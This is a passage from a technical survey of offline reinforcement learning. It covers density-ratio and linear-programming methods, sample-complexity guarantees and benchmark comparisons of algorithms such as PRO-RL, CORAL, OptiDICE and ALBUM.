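The residual should be zero for every g. With g = 1 everywhere, it equals (1−γ) times the difference between 1 and the average ratio, so at γ = 0.99 a residual of 0.001 means the average is off by 0.1. With g = Q^π, it equals the true return minus the ratio estimate. With a fitted Q, it equals the doubly robust estimate minus the ratio estimate, so checking whether these two estimates agree is a useful test.

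The effective sample size, as a share of the log, measures how much the estimate depends on a few transitions. In the D4RL tests, calibration reduced the average error by 81% when this share was at least 0.5 and by 75% when it was between 0.1 and 0.5. When the share was below 0.1, calibration increased the error by 17%.

The next table shows the results of the checks for four sets of ratios in the two-state example. The flow residual shown is the largest over all pairs, and the doubly robust estimate uses the Q that is 2 too high everywhere.

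| Ratios, in the usual order | Average | Flow residual | Effective share | Ratio estimate | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.4, 3.6, 0 (exact) | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.1, 1, 2, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.51 | 1.025 | 1.84 |
| 0, 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.8 |

The three wrong sets of ratios have larger effective sample sizes than the exact ratios, and two of them have the correct average. A large effective sample size therefore does not mean that the ratios are right, though a small one is a sign of noise. The flow residual and the gap between the two estimates reveal all three errors.

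None of these checks can make up for missing data. If the log does not contain (2,stay), a network can still output a ratio and a value for it, and two estimators that extrapolate the same way may agree on a wrong return. A user should therefore check how often the log contains the actions π would take, especially in the states π reaches after its first few steps.

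## Guarantees for learning a policy from logged data

A learner that uses logged data to choose among many policies may overrate a policy that the data barely covers and choose it for that reason. This risk doesn't arise in policy evaluation. Early theory dealt with it by assuming data on every policy the learner might consider, whereas the linear program requires data on only one good policy.

Suppose half the transitions in a log of the two-state example are (1,move) and half are (2,stay). The best policy's density ratios are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so its coverage coefficient is 1.8. The policy that stays in state 1 puts all its occupancy on (1,stay), which is not in the log. Its coefficient is therefore infinite, and no method can evaluate that policy from this log.

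An algorithm can therefore be guaranteed only to find a policy nearly as good as the best one the log covers. If the reward for staying in state 1 were 3 per step instead of 1, moving would no longer be optimal, but the log would be the same. Many theorems assume that the log covers an optimal policy, which a user cannot check from the log.

### What the density ratio saves

Writing the occupancies as μ = d^D × w restricts the search to logged state-action pairs, so the solution cannot include an unlogged action. In the example, only w(1,move) and w(2,stay) remain, and the flow constraints fix them at 0.2 and 1.8. A method based on action values also compares the values of unlogged actions, so one large overestimate for (1,stay) makes the greedy policy stay in state 1.

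Fitted Q-iteration, which applies the repeated regressions of FQE to the Bellman optimality equation, has a guarantee if the log covers all policies and the function class is Bellman complete, meaning closed under Bellman updates. Both conditions are strong. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, points out that in Go almost every position is reachable under some policy. Even with uniform data, the coverage coefficient then depends on the number of states.

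Completeness is an awkward condition because enlarging the class can break it. A class that contains only Q* is complete, since the Bellman update maps Q* to itself. Adding the zero function breaks completeness, because the update maps zero to the table of rewards, which is not in the class. Enlarging the class can never break realizability, the condition that the class contains the function sought.

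Pessimistic methods do not need the logged data to cover all policies. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) score each policy by the lowest value it receives from any function with a small Bellman error on the logged data, then choose the policy with the highest score. Their result for linear function approximation still assumes completeness, and the search for the best-scoring policy is computationally intractable.

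### Lower bounds for value functions

Realizability of the value functions is not enough to replace completeness. Che collects the known results for linear function classes. In the table, "enough" means that the number of transitions needed is polynomial in the number of features, the horizon, the number of actions and 1/ε.

| The function class | The data | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Contains Q^π for every policy | Features span all directions | No |
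| Contains Q^π for every policy | Separate transitions that cover every policy | No |
| Contains Q^π for every policy | Whole trajectories that cover every policy | Yes |
| Is Bellman complete | Cover every policy | Yes |
| Contains Q^π for one policy | Whole trajectories that cover that policy | No |
| Represents a linear MDP | Whole trajectories that cover one good policy | Yes |

The result in the first row comes from *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020). The same conditions would make ordinary regression easy, but bootstrapping can make errors grow exponentially with the horizon.

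Dylan Foster and colleagues proved the result in the second row in 2021. Their lower bound grows with the number of states, so learning becomes infeasible when the state space is very large. Tkachuk and colleagues showed in 2024 that data made up of whole trajectories can make such a problem solvable (third row). The fifth row gives a case where trajectories do not help.

Methods based on the linear program avoid these lower bounds because they also assume that a class W contains the right density ratio. Their sample bounds include log|W|, where |W| is the number of functions in the class. Suppose the MDPs in a hard construction differ in which half of N states is good. There are nearly 2ᴺ possibilities, so if W contains a different ratio for each, log|W| is close to 0.7N. The upper bound then also grows with the number of states, so it does not contradict the lower bound. The assumption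 helps when the user knows enough about the problem to choose a much smaller class.

### PRO-RL and the penalised Lagrangian

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave the first polynomial guarantee that requires neither completeness nor coverage of all policies. Its algorithm, PRO-RL, estimates the earlier penalised Lagrangian L(V,w) from the log and finds the saddle point. The penalty f is strongly convex, such as ½w², and has weight α. In each state s, the learned policy chooses action a with probability proportional to w(s,a)π_D(a|s), where π_D is the policy that generated the log. The guarantee requires the value class to contain the optimal V of the penalised problem, the class W to contain its optimal w, and the log to cover the corresponding policy.

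The penalty is there because the plain Lagrangian can fail even with infinite data. Zhan and colleagues show this with a two-step problem. From state A, the agent can go left to B, where it earns 1, or right to C, where only one of two actions earns 1. B and C therefore have the same optimal value, 1, but the log contains no actions taken in C.

Suppose the value class contains only the correct function, V = 1 everywhere. Every logged pair then has a Bellman residual of zero, so L = 1 for every w. The algorithm may therefore choose to go right, and it then has to guess which action to take in C.

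A penalty breaks this tie, but not always correctly. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, consider a log in which a quarter of the transitions go left from A, half go right from A and a quarter start in B. Going left requires a ratio of 2 in state A, but going right requires a ratio of only 1, so a penalty on w² favours going right. This does not contradict the theorem, because the penalised optimum sometimes goes right and so visits C, which the log does not cover.

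The basic theorem therefore requires coverage of two policies, the true optimum and the penalised one, for the learned policy to compete with the true optimum. Zhan and colleagues reduce this to one by capping the ratios, provided that the log follows the discounted occupancy of a single behaviour policy. If such a log contains moves into C, it also contains actions taken there.

### From saddle-point error to lost return

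The proof of the PRO-RL guarantee shows where each assumption enters. Let V* and w* solve the penalised problem exactly, and let ŵ be the ratio that the algorithm finds. Write L̂ for the sample average of L, and let e be the largest difference between L̂ and L over the two classes. Standard concentration bounds make e proportional to √(log(|𝒱||W|)/n) for n transitions, where 𝒱 is the value class, if the log and the sample of starting states are of similar size. Then

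L(V*,ŵ) ≥ L̂(V*,ŵ) − e

≥ min_V L̂(V,ŵ) − e

≥ min_V L̂(V,w*) − e

≥ min_V L(V,w*) − 2e

= L(V*,w*) − 2e

The second line requires V* to be in the value class. The third requires w* to be in W, since ŵ is the member of W that maximizes the minimum of L(V,w) over V. The last line holds because w* satisfies the flow constraints, which makes L(V,w*) the same for every V.

The penalty now turns a small shortfall in L into a small error in w. For f = ½w², L(V*,w) has curvature α in w and peaks at w*, so a shortfall of at most 2e implies

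E_D[ (ŵ − w*)² ] ≤ 4e/α

The remaining steps compare the two policies. In each state, add up the absolute differences between their action probabilities, and average the result over the states that the optimal policy visits. This average is at most twice the root-mean-square error in w. With rewards between 0 and 1, it costs at most a factor of 1/(1−γ) in normalised return, so

loss ≤ 4/(1−γ) × √(e/α)

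Because the average is over the optimal policy's states, the proof only requires the log to cover that policy, not the states that the learned policy visits.

### Why the penalty costs samples

Since e shrinks as 1/√n, the square root in the last bound makes the loss shrink only as n^(−1/4). Reaching a loss of ε relative to the penalised optimum therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ transitions. To come within ε of the true optimum, the user must also make α proportional to ε, which raises the number of transitions to the order of 1/ε⁶. Halving ε then multiplies the bound on transitions by 64, compared with 4 at the usual statistical rate of 1/ε².

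α may not need to be very small. In the earlier example with uniform data, a χ² penalty with any α up to 0.24 gave exactly the best policy. Zhan and colleagues prove that every finite MDP has such a threshold for penalties with bounded slope. A user who knew the threshold could set α to that value and need only 1/ε⁴ transitions, but the threshold depends on the MDP, which is unknown.

They also prove a rate of 1/ε² without any penalty, under much stronger coverage conditions. The log must cover every state that any policy can visit, and the optimal policy must visit each state at least a fixed fraction as often as the log does. The example with states A, B and C violates the second condition, because the policy that goes left never visits C.

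If the behaviour policy π_D is unknown, imitation learning on the reweighted log can produce the final policy. This adds an error of order 1/√n, which is small next to n^(−1/4). Standard saddle-point methods solve the optimisation efficiently when the two classes are convex, or when the problem remains convex in V and concave in w. Neural networks lack this structure, so the theorem for them includes any remaining optimisation error.

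### CORAL and the augmented Lagrangian

Rashidinejad and colleagues traced the failure of the plain Lagrangian to candidates that violate the flow constraints, and showed that it occurs even in problems with one state. Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0, and the value class contains only the correct value, 1. A candidate w that puts a total weight of 0.001 on the bad action and none on the good one has a Lagrangian of 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. This is so close to the optimum of 1 that sampling noise can easily hide the difference. Normalizing w into a probability distribution then gives a policy that always takes the bad action.

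The flow constraint for this problem requires the weights to sum to 1. An augmented Lagrangian subtracts the squared violation as well as the usual multiplier term, which lowers the candidate's score from 0.999 to 0.001. The true solution satisfies the constraint, so its score is unchanged and the method has no bias that must shrink with ε.

In an MDP, the corresponding penalty compares the state distribution that w implies with the one that the extracted policy actually produces. The second distribution is unknown, so the algorithm, CORAL, rewrites the penalty using a convex conjugate and another value-like function, u. One version also estimates the transition probabilities. The other avoids a model, but it needs a fourth function to prevent the bias that comes from using single next states, and it has to solve a nested problem that maximises over w, minimises over V and u, and then maximises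 again.

CORAL needs on the order of 1/ε² transitions, which is the best possible rate, and the data only have to cover the optimal policy. However, it assumes that the class for u contains the right function for every w in W, a condition similar to completeness. Rashidinejad and colleagues call the algorithm practical but leave experiments to future work.

Researchers originally introduced the f-divergence penalty to keep the policy close to the data. According to Rashidinejad and colleagues, the upper limit on w already does that, and the penalty helps by keeping the occupancies nearly valid. In one-state problems, a penalty with a suitable α does this well enough to reach 1/ε². They prove that in problems with several states and no transitions between them, no choice of α achieves this rate in every problem, because an α small enough to avoid bias makes the penalty too weak to keep the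 weights valid in every important state.

### Constraining the flow error directly

Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation*, reach the same rate with a simpler program. For any non-negative μ and rewards between 0 and 1, the reward under μ differs from the extracted policy's return by at most the total absolute flow error divided by 1−γ. They therefore put a limit on that error:

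maximise E_D[w(s,a) r(s,a)] over w in W

subject to Σ_s x(s) × (estimated flow error of w at s) ≤ E_n for every x in X

Here E_n = C√(2 log(|X||W|/δ)/n), C is the largest ratio allowed in W, and δ is a small failure probability. Each x assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every state. If x matches the signs of the flow errors, the sum equals the total of their absolute values.

The faulty occupancies from earlier were 0.05 on (1,move) and 0.95 on (2,stay). With the evenly split log, their ratios are 0.1 and 1.9, and their total flow error is 0.1. If C = 2 and |X||W|/δ = 10,000, then E_n is 0.27 for 1,000 transitions and 0.086 for 10,000. This candidate will usually be excluded with 10,000 transitions and allowed with 1,000.

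The true w* has no flow error, so it satisfies the constraints with high probability, and the program's solution must have at least as high an estimated reward as w*. The solution's true flow error is of order E_n, so the loss shrinks as 1/√n. The proof does not need curvature to get this rate. The program uses no value class, but X must contain the right sign pattern for every w in W, which is another completeness-type assumption. If W and X are convex, the problem is a convex program.

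Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the loss for full tables is √n_s/((1−γ)√n), where n_s is the number of states. The known lower bound is smaller by a factor of 1/√(1−γ), or about 3 at γ = 0.9.

A second algorithm by Ozdaglar and colleagues needs only realizability of V* and w*. It uses the log's state distribution as the starting distribution, so every policy's occupancy of a state is at least 1−γ times that state's share of the log. Imposing this lower bound on w rules out candidates with almost no weight in a state, such as the one that makes the plain Lagrangian fail in the two-action problem. The coverage condition is slightly stronger than usual, because the log must cover an optimal policy that uses every optimal action that appears in the log.

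The number of transitions is again proportional to 1/ε², but also to 1/gap², where the gap is the smallest difference in Q* between an optimal and a suboptimal action. In the two-state example, the gap is 2γ − 1, which is 0.8 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.51. This decrease multiplies the bound by 1,600 if nothing else changes. Yet at γ = 0.51, staying in state 1 forever loses only 0.04 of discounted return, so the bound is largest when choosing the wrong action loses the least return.

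Ozdaglar and colleagues left open whether a sample complexity of order 1/ε² is possible with ordinary single-policy coverage, realizability alone and no dependence on the gap. Comparing candidate policies with FORE, van der Laan and Kallus's 2026 evaluation method, does not settle the question, because FORE's function class would have to contain the ratios for every candidate policy.

### A weighted actor-critic

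Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use density ratios to check a value function instead of to define a policy. Their algorithm, A-Crab, alternates between a critic that evaluates the current policy pessimistically and an actor that improves it. The critic chooses Q to minimise

E_D[ Q(s,π) − Q(s,a) ] + β max_w | E_D[ w(s,a) (Q(s,a) − r − γQ(s′,π)) ] |

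where Q(s,π) is the average of Q over π's actions. The first term makes the policy look as poor as possible relative to the logged actions, and the second penalises violations of the Bellman equation. The actor then shifts probability towards actions with high Q, for example by multiplicative updates, and the output is a random choice among the policies from all rounds.

A-Crab's objective is linear in the Bellman errors, which avoids the bias that arises from squaring errors estimated from a single next state. ATAC, the algorithm A-Crab builds on, squares the errors and needs an extra correction. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem where ATAC's loss shrinks only as n^(−1/3), even though its function class is realizable and complete. A-Crab's loss shrinks as 1/√n, so it needs on the order of 1/ε² transitions to reach a loss of ε.

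A-Crab also measures coverage by the root-mean-square ratio instead of the largest. Suppose one of two actions makes up 99.99% of a log, and a policy takes the other action 1% of the time. The policy's largest ratio is 100, but its root-mean-square ratio is 1.4.

The guarantee applies to any policy whose ratio is in W, if Q^π is in the value class for every candidate policy π. The log must follow the behaviour policy's occupancy. The behaviour policy's ratio is 1 everywhere, so including the constant 1 in W ensures that the learned policy is not much worse than the behaviour policy over a wide range of β. Each round requires solving a min-max problem.

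On simulated robot data from D4RL, with eight random seeds, A-Crab had higher returns and less variation than ATAC on several datasets. Unlike the version in the theorem, the tested version added a squared Bellman error to the penalty, allowed any ratio between zero and a limit, and tuned that limit over eight values. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the improved rate caused the gains.

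### Linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, a log can be informative about pairs it does not contain. Jiang and Xie describe a coverage measure that depends only on a policy's average feature vector:

E_π[φ]ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ E_π[φ]

Here Σ_D is the average of φφᵀ over the log. In the two-state example, two of the three features indicate whether the next state is 1 or 2, and the third is the reward. Suppose the log contains every state-action pair equally often, except (2,move), which is missing. The missing pair's features equal those of (1,stay), plus half those of (1,move), minus half those of (2,stay). The policy that always moves has an infinite density ratio, but its feature coverage is 2.6.

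Gabbianelli, Neu and colleagues (2024) used this structure in *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*. They reparametrised the linear program so that transitions from the behaviour policy give low-variance gradient estimates. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ transitions, is computationally efficient and also works for average rewards.

Neu and Okolo improved the rate to 1/ε² for discounted problems in *Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent* (2024). They optimize over the average feature vectors that policies can produce, so the search has as many dimensions as there are features. The log needs to cover only the direction of the comparison policy's average feature vector, and the user doesn't have to know how well the log covers it. The earlier lower bounds do not apply because the linear MDP assumption implies completeness.

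### Reading the bounds

The table compares the assumptions of the algorithms. "Reference policy" means the policy against which the theorem measures the loss.

| Algorithm | Data must cover | Function classes must contain | Transitions | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-RL, against penalised optimum | Reference policy | Penalised V* and w* | 1/ε⁴ | One saddle point |
| PRO-RL, against true optimum | Reference policy, with capped ratios | V* and w* of the capped, penalised problem | 1/ε⁶ | One saddle point |
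| CORAL | Optimal policy | V*, w* and auxiliary functions for every w | 1/ε² | Nested min-max problem |
| Constrained program | Optimal policy | w* and the signs of flow errors for every w | 1/ε² | Convex program, if classes are convex |
| Lagrangian with lower limit on w | Optimal policy using all logged optimal actions | V* and w* | 1/(gap²ε²) | One saddle point |
| A-Crab | Reference policy, on average | Its ratio, and Q^π for every policy | 1/ε² | A min-max problem per round |
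| Feature-occupancy ascent | Reference policy's average features | Linear MDP | 1/ε² | Gradient steps |

The number of transitions each bound requires depends on more than the power of ε. For the evenly split log, with rewards halved to lie between 0 and 1, a target loss of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, PRO-RL's bound is about 34 trillion transitions, CORAL's is 32 billion and the constrained program's is 32,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last two have the same power of ε but differ by a factor of a million because CORAL's bound grows as 1/(1−γ)⁸ and the constrained program's as 1/(1−γ)². All three are upper bounds from general proofs and can far exceed the number of transitions needed here, since this log contains only two distinct ones.

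Some violations of the assumptions can be detected from the log. In the problem with states A, B and C, the wrong solution puts half its weight on going right from A and half on B. The log records arrivals in C, so a test function that equals 1 in C and 0 elsewhere shows a flow of one half into C and no weight there. The learner missed the error because its only value function had the same value in B and C. The flow-residual check should therefore include test functions that pick out states with many weighted arrivals and few logged actions.

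## Training neural networks on the linear program with logged data

The guarantees for PRO-RL and its successors assume that the learner finds the saddle point, but no known method is guaranteed to find it with neural networks. Researchers who train networks on the linear program have therefore looked for objectives that are easier to optimise. Some learn density ratios and turn them into a policy. Others learn values that satisfy the Bellman inequalities on the logged data, an approach that first matched strong conventional methods in 2026.

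### OptiDICE

In 2019, AlgaeDICE applied the f-divergence penalty to policy learning. It had to maximise over the policy, minimise over the values and maximise over the ratios, each nested inside the last. *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) imposed the flow constraints on states instead of state-action pairs, which removes the policy from the problem. The formula for the best ratios then replaces the maximisation over ratios, leaving a single minimisation over V.

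For each batch of logged transitions, OptiDICE updates four networks:

1. The value network V takes a gradient step on the penalised dual, using one sampled next state in each residual. This causes the bias described earlier, which disappears if transitions are deterministic.
2. A second network, e(s,a), learns to predict the residual of V. The formula for w needs the reward and the next state, which the log records only for the actions it contains, so e(s,a) supplies the residual for other actions.
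3. A third network imitates the behaviour policy π_D.
4. The policy network learns from the ratios w(s,a), computed from e(s,a).

With a full table, the policy is proportional to w(s,a) times the data distribution. When actions are continuous, the usual substitute is weighted behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions in proportion to their ratios:

maximise over π: E_D[ w(s,a) log π(a|s) ]

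*OptiDICE* reports that this did not work well. If the best policy is far from the behaviour policy, few logged transitions have a useful weight. In states that the best policy never visits, all the weights are zero and the policy network learns nothing, although a small mistake could take the agent there. Lee and colleagues therefore used an information projection, which trains the policy in every logged state:

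maximise over π: E_D[ Σ_a π(a|s) log w(s,a) − KL(π‖π_D) ]

The logarithm in the policy step requires positive ratios, so OptiDICE softens the χ² penalty. The ratio w is still 1 + δ/α for a positive residual δ, but it is exp(δ/α) for a negative one. The policy step also evaluates w at actions that may not appear in the logged data. OptiDICE avoids such actions when it trains V, but in the policy step only the KL term keeps the policy close to the data.

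Weighted cloning is still common. For example, *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for continuous actions. Cloning has a further weakness when several agents act together. Suppose two robots must pass each other, and in the log one goes left and the other right every time, with each robot going left in half the cases. If the robots are cloned separately, each chooses left half the time regardless of what the other does, so they collide half the time, though they never collide in the log. *AlberDICE* (2023) warns that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad.

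D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. OptiDICE beat all eight earlier methods it was compared with on seven of 15 tasks. It scored 111, 145 and 156 on three maze tasks, where the best earlier scores were 88, 34 and 41. On data from a half-trained walking robot, however, it scored only 22, compared with 81 for the best earlier method. OptiDICE stayed stable as γ rose to 1, whereas the values of conservative Q-learning (CQL), then the leading method, diverged.

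### Dual RL and the methods it recast

*Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) showed that several successful offline methods minimise the linear program's penalised dual with a semi-gradient, although most such methods did not appear to use the program at the time. A semi-gradient treats the next state's value, V(s′), as a constant during each update. OptiDICE instead uses the full gradient, which accounts for a network weight's effect on both V(s) and V(s′).

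CQL lowers the values of actions that its policy chooses and raises those of logged actions. To derive it, we start from the penalised evaluation program, with action values as the unknowns:

max over π, min over Q: (1−γ) E[Q(s₀,π)] + α E_D[ f*(δ/α) ]

Here δ = r + γQ(s′,π) − Q(s,a), and Q(s,π) is the average of Q over the policy's actions. For the penalty f(w) = (w−1)², the conjugate is f*(y) = y + y²/4. If the log follows the behaviour policy's discounted occupancy, the starting states and the discounted next states together have the same distribution as the logged states. The linear terms then combine, and apart from a constant the objective is

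E_D[ Q(s,π) − Q(s,a) ] + E_D[δ²]/(4α)

This is the objective of both CQL and ATAC, the algorithm that A-Crab builds on. The equivalence is not exact, because the derivation needs the next state's value to be a variable in the linear term but then holds it fixed in the squared term.

A second family of methods estimates the value of the best logged action without evaluating any unlogged ones. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) uses a regression that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, while Extreme Q-learning (XQL) uses an exponential loss. Sikchi and colleagues prove that XQL is the KL-penalised dual with a semi-gradient. They place IQL in the same family but give no such proof for it.

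The derivation explains why XQL's training is unstable. The KL conjugate is exponential, so a residual of 10α gives a gradient factor of e⁹, or about 8,100. Sikchi and colleagues replaced it with gentler functions and called the result f-DVL:

minimise over V: (1−λ) E_D[V(s)] + λ E_D[ g(Q(s,a) − V(s)) ]

With total variation as the divergence, g(y) = max(0, y), so the gradient factor never exceeds 1. With χ², a residual of 10 gives a factor of 6. A separate regression fits Q to r + γV(s′).

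For total variation, the minimising V is a quantile of the logged actions' values, and it approaches their maximum as λ approaches 1. If the best action in a state makes up a share p of the actions logged there, V equals that action's value once λ exceeds 1/(1+p). In state 1 of the two-state example, with both actions logged equally often, any λ above 2/3 gives V(1) = 18. If the best action makes up only 1% of the log, λ has to exceed 0.99.

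Sikchi and colleagues compared these methods on D4RL with seven random seeds. They found that the original XQL results came from the best point in each training run, so they reran XQL and scored the end of training. Averaging their scores by type of task gives:

| Method | Robot locomotion (9 tasks) | Ant mazes (6 tasks) | Kitchen (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78 | 51 | 48 |
| IQL | 77 | 63 | 53 |
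| XQL, rerun | 77 | 29 | 49 |
| f-DVL with χ² | 76 | 53 | 60 |
| f-DVL with total variation | 78 | 58 | 61 |

The new losses clearly improved on XQL in the ant mazes, where a four-legged robot has to find its way to a goal, but IQL still did better there. The new losses were best in the kitchen tasks, and all five methods were about equal on locomotion.

Dual RL also introduced ReCOIL, a method for imitation from mixed data. Earlier methods train a classifier to estimate the ratio between an expert's data and a larger set of poor data, which works badly when the two hardly overlap. ReCOIL needs no classifier because it mixes the poor data into both the agent's and the expert's distributions and makes the mixtures match. With one expert demonstration and a set of mostly poor data for a simulated hand twirling a pen, ReCOIL scored 95 and SMODICE, a classifier-based method, scored −3.

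The semi-gradient can produce weights that rank actions correctly but are useless for estimating a return, a problem these benchmarks do not measure. With the next state's value held fixed, the condition for a minimum only makes the weights average the same constant in every state, and no longer balances the flow into and out of each state. For uniform data in the two-state example, weights of 0, 2, 2 and 0 meet this condition and give the best policy, but the reweighted average reward is 1 instead of 1.8.

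### ODICE and Diffusion-DICE

Methods that used the full gradient typically performed much worse than the best methods that constrained only the actions. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024) explained this in *ODICE* by splitting the gradient into a forward part, taken at the current state, and a backward part, taken at the next state. Networks often represent consecutive states similarly, so the two parts can nearly cancel.

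Suppose a network represents V(1) as a and V(2) as a + b, and the log contains a move from state 1 to state 2. The step size is set so that the forward part alone would raise V(1) by 1.

| Update | Change in V(1) | Change in V(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward part only | +1 | +1 |
| Full gradient | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Orthogonal gradient | +1 | +0.1 |

ODICE uses the orthogonal gradient, which removes the component of the backward part that lies along the forward part. The remaining component cannot undo the change to V(1), but it still limits the unwanted change to V(2). *ODICE* reports state-of-the-art results on offline reinforcement learning and imitation tasks.

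*Diffusion-DICE* changed the policy extraction instead. A diffusion model generates an action by starting from noise and removing it in small steps, guided by the gradient of the log-probability. Because the optimal policy is proportional to π_D(a|s) w(s,a), this gradient is a sum of two:

∇ log π(a|s) = ∇ log π_D(a|s) + ∇ log w(s,a)

A diffusion model trained on the log supplies the first term. A second network learns the guidance using only logged actions, with a correction for the noise at each step. Unlike a single Gaussian, this policy can represent two separate good actions without favouring the point between them. The guidance can still lead to an action that is only locally optimal, so the method generates several candidates and chooses among them.

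### Solving for Q and V together

Solving the value LP gives a learner V* but no policy, because comparing actions also requires knowing their rewards and next states. The learner has to recover the policy from the dual, which is why most offline work learned ratios. A program whose only unknown is Q gives a policy directly, but each of its constraints involves every action at the next state. Suppose a log of the two-state example contains only (1,move) and (2,stay). The program still requires Q(1,move) to be at least 0.9 times Q(2,move), but the log has no data for Q(2,move). If a network outputs 30 for Q(2,move), Q(1,move) has to be at least 27.

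Yang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2026, avoid both problems by making Q and V unknowns in one program, the Lifted Bellman LP:

minimise Σ c_Q(s,a) Q(s,a) + Σ c_V(s) V(s)

subject to Q(s,a) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

and V(s) ≥ Q(s,a)

The constraints apply only to logged pairs, and P is the transition frequency in the log. The only solution is V* and Q*, here the optimal values for an agent restricted to logged actions. The constraints make V at least V*, as in Neu and Okolo's program for linear MDPs, which has the same two kinds of constraint. The first constraint then makes Q at least Q*. Because the weights c are positive, minimizing the objective lowers V and Q to these bounds.

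Neu and Okolo's objective contains only V, so with a full table Q is partly undetermined. In the two-state example with all four pairs logged, Q(1,stay) could be anything from 17.2 to 18, and at 18 staying and moving have equal value. The positive weight on Q brings Q(1,stay) down to 17.2.

If transitions are deterministic and every logged trajectory ends in a terminal state, the solution lies between the best logged return and the true optimal value. It can exceed the best logged return by joining good parts of different trajectories. The condition on endings matters because the theory assigns a value of zero to any state that the log never shows the agent leaving. In a task with a reward of −1 per step until the goal, zero is the highest possible value, so a trajectory cut off in the middle of a maze would look like a success.

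### Rows that look K steps ahead

For a logged segment of K steps, let

y_K = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴷ⁻¹r_K−1 + γᴷV(s_K)

Yang and colleagues add the constraints Q(s₀,a₀) ≥ y_K and V(s₀) ≥ y_K to speed up training. If transitions are deterministic, the one-step constraints together already imply both, so the added constraints don't change the solution. If the only reward lies at the end of a 100-step corridor, repeated one-step updates need 100 rounds to carry it back to the start, while ten-step constraints need 10.

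In ordinary multi-step regression, poor logged actions pull the value estimate down, and the learner has to correct for them. A lower bound avoids this because a bad segment gives only a weak bound, which has no effect if another constraint already requires a higher value.

### ALBUM's loss and the run that diverged

Networks cannot enforce the constraints exactly, so Yang and colleagues replace each one with a hinge penalty. Writing [x]₊ for x when x is positive and zero otherwise, the loss is the average over the log of

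ω_Q Q + ω_V V + λ_B [r + γV(s′) − Q]₊ + λ_E [Q − V]₊ + λ_K ( [y_K − Q]₊ + [y_K − V]₊ )

The algorithm, called ALBUM, treats y_K as a constant in each update. Its policy is a Gaussian whose mean maximises Q minus a penalty on the squared distance from the logged action. As in OptiDICE, training the values uses only logged actions, but the policy can depend on Q's values at other actions, where Q has not been trained.

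With full tables, the hinge loss has the same solution as the program if λ_B and λ_E exceed the largest optimal multipliers of their constraints. These thresholds are finite but depend on the data. In a log without terminal states, the multipliers of the one-step Bellman constraints average (ω_Q + ω_V)/(1−γ). With ω_Q + ω_V = 0.15 and γ = 0.995, the average is 30, so λ_B would have to exceed 30, but ALBUM uses 2.5. The exactness theorem therefore does not cover ALBUM's settings on such a log, and Yang and colleagues do not use it to analyse the neural version.

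They use a weaker condition to prevent the values from falling without limit. Lowering every Q and V by 1 reduces the objective by ω_Q + ω_V. It also increases the violation of each one-step Bellman row by 1−γ, and of each K-step row by 1, because y_K stays fixed. The penalties can stop the fall only if

λ_B(1−γ) + 2λ_K ≥ ω_Q + ω_V

With the default settings, the left side of the condition is 2.0125 and the right side is 0.15. To test the condition, Yang and colleagues set λ_K to zero on a large ant maze, which reduced the left side to about 0.013. The lowest learned value fell to around −10⁶, although no true value in this task can be below −200. Only 1% of samples satisfied the one-step Bellman constraint, and the success rate was close to zero.

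With λ_K at zero and one-step penalties large enough to satisfy the condition, the values stayed finite, but the best success rates on three tasks were only 4.2%, 2.0% and 0.5%. With the K-step constraints, the success rate was about 93% on each task. Almost all of the performance on these tasks therefore depended on constraints that are redundant in theory.

### ALBUM on OGBench

OGBench is a collection of offline tasks in which simulated robots cross mazes, move a ball or manipulate objects. Yang and colleagues tested ALBUM on 50 tasks in ten environments, with eight seeds and a million training steps. ALBUM's average success rate was 43.4%, compared with 31.0% for ReBRAC, an actor-critic method. Both use simple policies. FQL averaged 43.6% with a flow policy, which generates actions by gradually transforming noise and can represent more complicated distributions.

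Most deep methods compute their regression targets from a target network, a slowly changing copy of the value network. Many also train several value networks to limit overestimation. ALBUM uses neither a target network nor multiple value networks. The next table shows success rates on three tasks when both are removed from the other methods.

| Method | Large ant maze | Scene | 3×3 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
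| ALBUM | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.0 |
| FQL, complete | 88.0 | 84.8 | 10.8 |
| FQL, one value network, no target network | 45.8 | 35.2 | 12.0 |
| ReBRAC, complete | 95.8 | 52.0 | 6.5 |
| ReBRAC, one value network, no target network | 0.0 | 10.8 | 4.2 |

Adding a second value network to ALBUM changed its results by less than one point. For FQL and ReBRAC, most of the drop in performance came from removing the extra value networks. Removing only the target network reduced FQL's average by 5% and ReBRAC's by 16%. The reduced versions kept the settings tuned for the complete ones, so retuning might have recovered some of the loss.

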